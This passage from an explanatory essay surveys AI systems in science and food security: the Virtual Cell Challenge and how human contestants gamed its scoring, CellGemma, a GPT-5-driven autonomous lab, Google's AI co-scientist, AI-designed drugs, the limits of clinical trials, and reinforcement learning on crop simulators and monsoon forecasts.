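A good simulator would let a system practise without risking patients. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a simulator trained on hospital records can amplify their biases, because they reflect doctors' habits as well as patients' biology. Many biologists are therefore starting with a single cell, where they can run controlled experiments.

A virtual cell is a model meant to predict how a real cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. About 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, and Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* suggests that such a model could help more succeed by finding drugs that move cells from a diseased state to a healthy one. The institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest to measure progress. Its experimenters reduce the activity of one gene at a time and record the activity of about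 18,000 genes in each cell, which contestants must predict.

The 2025 contest used stem cells and three main measures:

- The differential expression score is the share of the genes that really changed that the model correctly identifies. If 100 genes changed and the model names 300, only its 100 largest predicted changes count.
- The perturbation discrimination score ranks how close a prediction is to the true effect of the right gene, compared with the effects of other genes. A perfect match scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.
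- The mean absolute error is the average difference between predicted and measured activity across all genes.

Almost every entry did worse than a simple baseline on the third measure. Doing far worse carried no extra penalty, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures.

### Higher scores without better predictions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* that a team could often raise its discrimination score by multiplying every prediction by the same number. Suppose two genes are measured, and turning down gene A actually changes them by (6, 2), while turning down gene B changes them by (1, −1). The contest measured distance by adding up the differences.

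| Prediction for gene A | Distance from A's true effect | Distance from B's true effect | Closer effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 2 | B, which is wrong |
| (5, 5) | 4 | 10 | A, which is right |
| (20, 20) | 32 | 40 | A, which is right |

The last prediction is far too large, but it gets a perfect score for telling A from B. Liu and colleagues, whose team finished third, argue that this is a property of the measure and not a hack. They have a point, since scaling works only if the prediction already points in roughly the right direction. When they used results from another cell line as predictions, the contest's measure gave a score close to what guessing would get, while a measure that considered only direction gave nearly 0.8.

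Other tricks needed no biology. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, a student who blogs as claudiachu99 explains that entrants supplied their own untreated cells for comparison. She set the gene activity in those cells close to zero and predicted the same average cell for every gene. This made the most active genes appear to have changed most, and those genes also changed most often in the real data. The entry scored 10.19 overall on the training data. A more honest attempt, which matched each gene to a similar experiment, had scored 5.8 on the validation data. She thought of the trick too late to test it on the official leaderboard.

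In an early experiment by her team, matching each unknown gene to the one with the most similar name scored 4.78, slightly better than the 4.46 for matching genes by their known functions. The exact figures mean little because the organisers had not yet corrected an error in the scoring.

AlphaFold's contest was harder to game because it measured error in the predicted positions of atoms. claudiachu99 points out that nobody has much intuition for what a list of 18,000 gene activities should look like, so it is hard to notice when a high-scoring prediction makes no sense.

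### Did a broader score help?

The organisers drew the same lesson, and Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that narrow scoring "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". The second contest combined six measures in its scoring and supplied no training set. It used six unfamiliar cell lines, three for practice and three for the final test. Teams saw only untreated cells from each line and had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes.

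A laboratory at the gene-sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, well ahead of two independent researchers on 0.3348. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams whose methods are known all began with real measurements of the same genes in other cells, then adjusted them for the new cells. Public data for just two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes. Illumina also had its own atlas of experiments in more than 200 cell lines, while the runners-up combined 222 public datasets.

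The models adjusted their predictions too little between cell types. In the ten best entries on the practice cells, the predicted effects of turning down the same gene in different cell types had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured effects. Real experiments on those cells typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said the models add little to what researchers could learn by looking up a measurement from another cell line.

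The broader score still had some quirks. A team could predict the same average change and still move its score by 0.004, more than the gap between third and fourth place, just by generating the individual cells differently.

On 1 December 2026, DeepMind and its academic partners released a stronger model, CellGemma. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 564 million single-cell profiles and recovered 49% of the signal that a perfect model could, given the noise in the data. Predicting the cell population's average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similar coverage recovered 31%.

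Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to look for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. Several of its suggestions worked in the laboratory, though the effects varied between cell lines. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* describes a filmed example in which immune cells cleared the cancer cells after treatment with one of the drugs, but not without it. This is better evidence than a leaderboard position because it shows directly whether the cancer cells died.

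These models learned from experiments that people designed and ran, rather than by acting themselves, and CellGemma also starts from a language model trained on text. To teach itself, a model would need a simulator accurate enough to practise in. Biohub (2026), a research organisation that has committed $500 million to data for this work, expects a highly accurate model of the cell to need orders of magnitude more data than now exists.

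### Laboratories that run their own experiments

A system can also have robots carry out its experiments. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. They wanted to make proteins more cheaply without growing living cells, by mixing the necessary parts of a cell in a dish. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each produced, and the model used the results to design the next batch.

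According to OpenAI, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes over six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the best previous method, with 27% more protein per litre. R&D World puts the final cost at $422 a gram, so the earlier method cost about $700 a gram.

The system chose its own experiments and had a grounded reward, the measured cost. But GPT-5 had learned from an enormous amount of human text, and it was also given internet access and a paper describing the best existing method. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant. The $422 figure is for a standard glowing protein that laboratories use for tests. Cheaper protein would help people who develop medicines, but the experiment did not test whether any medicine works.

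ManufacturingTomorrow reports that the work took six months, or about a month per round. Robots let the system try 6,000 recipes in each round, but it had only five chances to apply what it had learned to the next round.

### Ranking ideas before testing them

When each experiment is slow, it pays to choose carefully. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, uses several copies of the Gemini language model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and improve the best. A tournament decides which are best. The system compares two hypotheses at a time, often through a simulated debate, and updates their Elo ratings:

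new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. A hypothesis with that rating has an expected result of 0.24 against one rated 1,400. If it wins, its result is 1, and with K = 32 its rating rises by 24 points.

The tournament resembles self-play, except that a language model has to pick the winner, whereas in Go the rules decide it. The tournament generates its own comparisons, but the knowledge behind them comes from scientific papers and other human writing. Gottweis and colleagues found that higher-rated answers to a set of difficult science questions tended to be more accurate. This is useful evidence for the ratings, although those questions had known answers.

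Laboratory tests provide an independent check on the system's ideas. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose which ones to test, and some of those slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. In another test, the system took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it. *New Scientist* later reported that one of the team's earlier papers, which the system had received, contained an important part of the answer. The result still shows some skill at combining published findings, but it isn't evidence that the system can judge an idea nobody has come close to testing.

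### Drugs designed with AI

By mid-October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The strongest trial results among such drugs are for zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it using Schrödinger software that combines machine learning with simulations of how molecules bind, and the Japanese company Takeda later bought the drug.

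Zasocitinib has completed phase 3, the large trials that usually come last before a company applies for approval. *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill* (Beaney, 2025) describes two randomised trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking. The table, based on Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, shows the share of patients with completely clear skin after 16 weeks.

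| | Zasocitinib | Apremilast, an older pill | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 33.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Second trial | 25.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

For every three or four patients treated with zasocitinib instead of a placebo, one more would have clear skin. In June 2026, a further trial compared it with Sotyktu, a newer pill that acts on the same protein. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026), a news report reposted by Awesome Capital. Takeda was then preparing to apply for approval.

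These results are for clear skin, which patients want for its own sake, rather than for a substitute measure that may not reflect what matters to them. They are good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule. But people had already identified the protein to target and shown that blocking it works, and chemists guided the search, so it is debatable how much "AI-designed" means here.

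Rentosertib has a better claim to the label because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein it targets and to generate the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and breathing capacity is an indirect measure of whether patients will live longer. IntuitionLabs regards rentosertib as the most advanced AI drug and discusses a phase 3 trial. Insilico's models learned from human experiments and publications, so neither drug is an example of AI learning without human data.

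### How few rounds a clinical trial allows

The number of chances to learn from patients is easy to estimate:

rounds = years available ÷ years per trial

If a trial takes four years, including recruitment and analysis, a system can learn from five successive rounds of trials in 20 years, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games.

A trial can compare several policies at once, but each policy needs many patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 40% to 35%, researchers need about 1,470 patients per policy, or 14,700 for ten policies. If the system learned only which of the ten did best, five trials could distinguish at most 10⁵ policies. The AI Clinician chooses one of 25 doses in each of 750 states, which gives about 10¹⁰⁴⁸ possible policies.

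A real system would do better than this, because it could start from what doctors already know and learn from each patient's progress as well as from the final count. Trials can also be much faster. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial took about three months to show that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. At that speed, 20 years would allow 80 rounds. But RECOVERY could quickly enrol many patients with the same disease and count deaths after 28 days. A treatment meant to prevent dementia might need ten years of follow-up, which would allow only two rounds in the same period.

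A simulator would overcome this limit if it could predict trial results before the trials finished. Its developers could give outsiders sealed predictions for the next 50 phase 3 trials. If half of those trials succeeded, someone guessing by coin toss would get 40 or more right about once in 84,000 attempts. Beating specialists' forecasts would be a harder test. The trials should include some drugs that improve a substitute endpoint but harm patients, as the drugs in CAST did, because a simulator that had learned only the usual link between the endpoint and patients' health would get those trials wrong.

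The next step would be to train a sepsis policy in the simulator and randomly assign hospitals to use it or continue usual care. Fewer deaths in the hospitals using it would show that the policy worked, but it might have worked because doctors' existing practice gave it a good starting point. If the system then trained further in the simulator and the new version beat the old one in a second trial, that would be strong evidence that training in the simulator could replace many of the missing rounds.

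## What attempts on food security have shown

Farming has an advantage over medicine for learning by trial and error because researchers can treat neighbouring plots differently without endangering anyone's life, then weigh the harvest. Several groups have trained reinforcement learning systems to fertilise and water crops, nearly always in simulators. But a larger harvest is only one part of food security, and the other parts are harder to score.

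### What food security means

Governments agreed on a definition at the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996. Food security exists when all people, at all times, can reach and afford enough safe and nutritious food for an active and healthy life. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) divides this into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Enough food in the region, from harvests, stocks, imports or aid | Drought halves the harvest |
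| Access | People can get to the food and pay for it | The shops are full, but labourers have lost their wages |
| Use | People's bodies get the nutrients they need | Children eat plenty of rice but lack iron |
| Stability | The other three last all year, every year | A family eats well after one harvest and goes hungry before the next |

People need all four, so a weighted sum would be a poor score for this definition. It would let a very large harvest make up for wages too low to buy any of it.

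### How the UN measures hunger

The UN's main measure of hunger is the prevalence of undernourishment, the share of people whose usual diet provides too little energy. FAO can't record what everyone eats, so it estimates the share from three numbers: the average energy available per person per day (D), the minimum an average person needs (M), and how unequally people eat (CV, the standard deviation divided by the average). If diets follow a lognormal curve, then

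share undernourished = Φ((ln(M/D) + s²/2) / s), with s² = ln(1 + CV²)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose a country has 2,300 calories per person, people need 1,800, and CV is 0.30. The formula gives 25%. If food becomes more equally distributed and CV falls to 0.25, the share drops to 19%. To get the same result without changing the distribution, the country would need about 130 more calories per person, or 6% more food.

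The Food Insecurity Experience Scale asks people directly. It has eight yes-or-no questions, which range from whether they worried about running out of food to whether they went a whole day without eating. The chance of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a is the severity of the person's food insecurity and b is the severity of the experience in the question. This is the formula that reward models use to compare two answers, but here people report what happened to them, so the result counts as a grounded measurement by Silver and Sutton's test.

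UN agencies, governments and charities classify food emergencies using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which places an area in one of five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. The usual thresholds for famine are that a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and two people in 10,000 die each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. Analysts compare whatever evidence they have and agree on a phase, so the classification still requires judgement, especially where war keeps survey teams out.

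### Measures that disagree

About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, faced hunger in 2025, down from 8.1% in 2024, according to WHO's *UN report* (2026). On a scale based on people's reported experiences, 2.1 billion had moderate or severe food insecurity. Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026) gives a range of 608 to 696 million for the number facing hunger. That range is about six times as wide as the year's fall of 14 million, although errors that recur every year would partly cancel out when the two years are compared.

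Whether hunger has declined also depends on how it is measured. Since 2015 the share of people facing hunger has fallen slightly, from 8% to 7.8%, but the number has risen by about 50 million because the population has grown. The decade would therefore be a small success for a system rewarded for lowering the share, but a failure for one rewarded for lowering the number.

A policy can also improve one measure of food security without improving another. The economists Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller gave randomly chosen poor households in two Chinese provinces large subsidies on rice or wheat flour. Staple food became cheaper, but they found no evidence that nutrition improved, and it may have become worse in some households. Families could use the savings to buy tastier food with fewer nutrients for the money. In 2023 India banned exports of most non-basmati white rice to hold down prices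 at home, and world rice prices reached their highest level in about 15 years. Such a ban can help shoppers in India while making rice more expensive for families in countries that import it.

Low yields are only one cause of hunger. In Africa, where 309 million people were hungry in 2025, a panel of food experts quoted by Down To Earth blames conflict, climate shocks, debt and dependence on imported food. According to WHO, 70 to 75% of what consumers spend on food pays for steps after the food leaves the farm, such as processing and transport. If AI cut the part of the price that goes to farms by a fifth and shoppers received the whole saving, food would be only 5 or 6% cheaper.

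### Turning crop models into practice fields

Agronomists already had simulators called crop growth models. As *CropGym* (2021) explains, these use equations to estimate each day's growth from light, water and nutrients. Most required a full season's plan in advance, so programmers had to rewrite them before a learning system could act during the season. The table compares three of the resulting environments.

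| | gym-DSSAT | CropGym | WOFOSTGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Maize in Florida | Winter wheat in the Netherlands | 25 crops |
| State: what the system sees | 12 measurements, including growth stage, leaf area and rain | Recent weather and the condition of the crop | A selection from 210 variables |
| Actions | Up to 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare each day | 0, 20 or 40 kg of nitrogen each week | Four amounts each of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water |
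| Reward | Nitrogen taken up by the plants, minus half the nitrogen applied | Extra grain, minus a multiple of the nitrogen applied | For example, yield minus a multiple of fertiliser and water |

Gautron, Padrón and colleagues (2022), in *gym-DSSAT*, trained a standard reinforcement learning program for a million simulated seasons, which took about an hour and a half on a laptop. They then compared it with the fertiliser plan from a real experiment of 1982, over 1,000 seasons with new weather. These are the averages per hectare:

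| | No fertiliser | Expert plan | Learned plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain (kg) | 1,141 | 3,687 | 3,463 |
| Nitrogen applied (kg) | 0 | 116 | 83 |
| Number of applications | 0 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Nitrate washed out of the soil (kg) | 15.9 | 18.0 | 18.3 |

The learned plan used 28% less nitrogen than the expert plan and produced 6% less grain. That is an efficient use of fertiliser, but a country short of food might prefer the expert plan. The reward didn't include nitrate loss. Gautron and colleagues describe this loss as slightly lower under the learned plan, but it is slightly higher in their figures, and the difference is tiny compared with the variation between seasons.

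They also point out that their reward would be hard to use on a farm. A simulator gives the amount of nitrogen the plants take up each day, but measuring this in a field would require destroying plants and analysing them in a laboratory.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, did put nitrate into the reward:

reward = w₁ × crop weight − w₂ × nitrogen applied − w₃ × nitrate lost − w₄ × penalty for a large total

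Crop weight counts once, at harvest, while the other terms accumulate daily. In a simulated Florida season without irrigation, the learned plan applied 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare, grew 6,311 kg of maize plants and lost 33 kg of nitrate. The best of three standard plans applied 160 kg, grew 5,190 kg and lost 97 kg. The learned plan was better on all three measures, so it would score higher with any positive weights. In Iowa, it matched the best standard plan with 14% less nitrogen. But crop weight here includes everything above the ground, so a kilogram of stalk counts as much as a kilogram of grain.

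Other results are less favourable. A later version of CropGym did about as well as a fixed schedule overall, but it applied nitrogen in two dry test years when the best amount was none. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025), in *WOFOSTGym*, found that learning systems easily beat a simple schedule of nitrogen and water on wheat but did worse than such a schedule on jujube, a fruit tree, over three seasons. When they trained a system to grow potatoes with a large penalty for fertiliser runoff, some runoff still occurred, even when the system had data on rainfall and the fertiliser on the soil.

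*Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback* (2023) describes a similar system for irrigation, trained to maximise wheat profits using weather from 1981 to 2010. The system then beat the conventional rule on weather from 2011 to 2020, again in a simulator.

### How the weights choose the plan

Learning can sometimes find a plan that is better in every way, as in Florida. Once it has used up such opportunities, the weights decide. Here is an example with invented figures, where maize sells for $0.20 a kilogram and nitrogen costs $1 a kilogram:

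reward = 0.20 × yield − 1 × nitrogen applied − w × nitrate lost

| Plan, per hectare | Nitrogen | Yield | Nitrate lost | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = $5 | Reward, w = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 kg | 6,000 kg | 10 kg | 1,140 | 1,090 | **940** |
| Medium | 120 kg | 7,200 kg | 20 kg | 1,320 | **1,220** | 920 |
| Heavy | 200 kg | 7,800 kg | 60 kg | **1,360** | 1,060 | 160 |

The heavy plan is best if nitrate is assigned no cost, the medium plan if that cost, w, is between $1 and $18, and the light plan if it is higher. The farmer pays for the nitrogen, but the nitrate affects people downstream, and measurements on the farm can't determine how much their water should count.

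Prices can also change which plan scores best. If the price of nitrogen doubles to $2, the medium plan scores 1,200 and the heavy one 1,160, even when w is zero. For this reason, Gautron and colleagues avoided prices and chose a fixed penalty with expert advice. CropGym's developers made each kilogram of nitrogen cancel out ten kilograms of wheat, rather than the two or so that market prices implied, to give more weight to the environment. A different team could reasonably have chosen five or twenty.

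### From the simulator to the field

*Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) describes one of the few tests of reinforcement learning on real plants. The system watered six almond trees. It lost reward if the soil became too wet or too dry, and otherwise received more for using less water. At one decision a day, training in an orchard would have taken 384 years, so the system trained in a simulator fitted to two months of readings from the same trees. If the simulator predicted that the system's chosen amount of water would be unsafe, a conventional method took over.

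Over 15 days, the system used up to 9.52% less water than the conventional method, and Ding reports no harm to the trees. The engineering results are encouraging, but the test ended long before anyone could measure the almond yield.

Larger trials in England tested a system that had learned from records of past harvests rather than by reinforcement learning. Official advice on nitrogen left plenty of room for improvement. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six wheat fields for which the official guide recommended 190 to 210 kg of nitrogen per hectare, but the most profitable amounts turned out to range from 10 to 322 kg.

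In the 2024–25 season, the system's plans produced yields that did not differ significantly from those of standard practice at any of five sites. At one site, its plan used 197 kg of nitrogen instead of 320 kg. But the grain contained less protein at all five sites, and the drop was statistically significant at four. At one, protein fell from 12.1% to 10.2%. Millers typically want 13%, so a farmer could harvest the same tonnage but earn less.

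The next season, growers could report practical problems to a language model, which revised the plan for an agronomist to approve. Of 18 revisions, 17 dealt with waterlogged fields, machinery, budgets or protein targets. In the other, the model treated milling wheat as wheat for animal feed, and the agronomist caught the mistake. At the two sites with a comparison, the revised plans used 24% and 12.5% less nitrogen, with no significant difference in yield or protein. Each plan had only four plots per site, so the trials could have missed a loss large enough to matter to a farmer.

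The growers supplied information that the prediction model lacked, much as clients remind Simon's architect of further requirements. Practice in a crop simulator alone would not have taught a system that a tractor couldn't enter a field in February.

### Too few seasons

A simulator must also match the place where farmers will use its advice. *NDRL* (2025) describes one that researchers fitted to a single cotton farm in Xinjiang, in western China. Its yield errors were 5.0% in 2023 and 2.7% in 2024. That is excellent accuracy for that farm, but it is little evidence that the simulator would work for cotton in Texas or during a drought in Xinjiang. Solow and colleagues also advise caution in applying policies from their simulator to real fields.

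A program can also learn from past field trials. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) replays maize trials from the American Midwest, in which groups of plots under the same conditions received different amounts of nitrogen. The program picks an amount, and its reward is the profit from the plots that received that amount. This avoids much of the trouble with hospital records, where doctors give sicker patients different doses. But the program can try only amounts that the researchers tried, and the trials covered only three seasons.

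AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while most farms have one or two harvests a year. Planting more plots helps less than you might expect, because neighbouring plots share the same weather. Suppose the advantage of a new plan varies by W tonnes from year to year and by P tonnes from plot to plot. The error in its estimated advantage is then

error = √(W²/years + P²/(years × plots per year))

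If W and P are both 1, testing 100 plots in one year gives an error of 1.00 tonnes, while testing ten plots a year for ten years gives an error of 0.33 tonnes. Trials in many regions would sample more kinds of weather at once, but the best plan may differ between regions.

### What the Green Revolution achieved and left out

The Green Revolution was a far larger test of pursuing higher yields. In the 1960s, plant breeders introduced short, sturdy wheat and rice that could hold up heavy heads of grain when farmers added fertiliser. With the new wheat, irrigation and guaranteed prices, Indian farmers raised their harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

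The economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender compared countries by when improved varieties of their main crops became available. They estimated that these varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have reduced 2010 income per person by 17%. Another team studied more than 600,000 births and found that infant deaths fell as the new varieties spread. Yield was therefore a useful proxy for welfare.

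It also left things out. Cheap or free electricity encouraged farmers in Punjab to pump groundwater faster than rain replaced it. Indian farmers planted more wheat and rice, and the supply per person of pulses, an important source of protein and iron, roughly halved between 1961 and 2000. Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon found that Indian children had worse health if they were conceived in a month when water contained high levels of fertiliser chemicals. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, pursuing the proxy used up things it didn't measure.

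Scholars disagree about how much hunger the Green Revolution prevented. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, drawing on recent histories of India, argues that total food production there grew no faster than before, and that the main change was that wheat made up a larger share of it. Gollin and colleagues' estimate covers many countries, so it could be right even if Stone is right about India. Critics and defenders also disagree about how much of the damage to blame on the seeds. Free electricity would have encouraged farmers to pump water even if they had grown older varieties, and a government could have promoted the new wheat while charging for power.

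### AI forecasts for the monsoon

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry used AI to help farmers decide when to plant. It texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, of when the monsoon's steady rains would reach them. The forecasts combined two models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European weather centre, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. The monsoon started early that year and then stalled for about three weeks, a pause the forecasts had predicted.

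The AI models learned from decades of recorded weather rather than by self-learning. Every prediction has a known answer in those records, and forecasts are also simple to score. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain in a particular week, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

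A better score doesn't always make a forecast more useful. Suppose a farmer who sows at the first rain gains 3,000 rupees if the rain continues but loses 9,000 if it stops and the seedlings die. Sowing pays only if the chance of continued rain is above 75%. A forecast that correctly raises the chance from 80% to 90% doesn't change her decision, but one that lowers it to 60% means she should wait.

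The ministry therefore also asked farmers about their decisions in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Between 31% and 52% said they had changed their planting plans, mostly land preparation and sowing time. The surveys had no comparison group, so they don't show how many would have changed their plans anyway.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that farmers respond to forecasts, although it used a different forecasting method. Fiona Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana to receive a monsoon forecast, insurance or neither. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who received good news spent more on seed and other supplies. A forecast can help even though farmers, who know their own debts and fields, still make the decisions.

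### Which parts have a usable score

| Part of the problem | Is there a usable score? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When the rains will arrive | Yes, within weeks | Whether farmers can act on the forecast |
| Fertiliser and water for one field | Mostly, from yield, protein, cost and nitrate | Agreed weights, and more than one or two results a year |
| Whether families have enough to eat | Partly, from surveys | A quick way to separate a policy's effect from those of prices, weather and war |
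| How to balance farmers, shoppers and people downstream | No | Agreement on what each group is owed |

Self-learning currently has its best chance in the second row. The evidence would be much stronger if a policy trained in a simulator beat good local agronomists on farms the simulator had never been fitted to, over at least five seasons, including one with a drought. Researchers would need to measure protein, groundwater and nitrate as well as yield. If the policy beat the agronomists only on farms like those in its simulator, each new region would need its own data first.

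A further trial could test whether success in the second row leads to success in the third. Researchers would randomly assign villages to receive the policy's advice, then survey everyone with the experience scale, including labourers who buy all their food. WHO estimates that 56.6% of people in Africa face moderate or severe food insecurity. If households in the same village are only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the trial would need about 80 villages in each group, with 20 households surveyed in each village, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 57% to 50%. If food insecurity fell among labourers as well as farmers, a ministry would have good reason to use harvests as a proxy for hunger in similar regions. If harvests rose but the labourers were no better fed, the ministry would need to look at wages, prices and transport instead.
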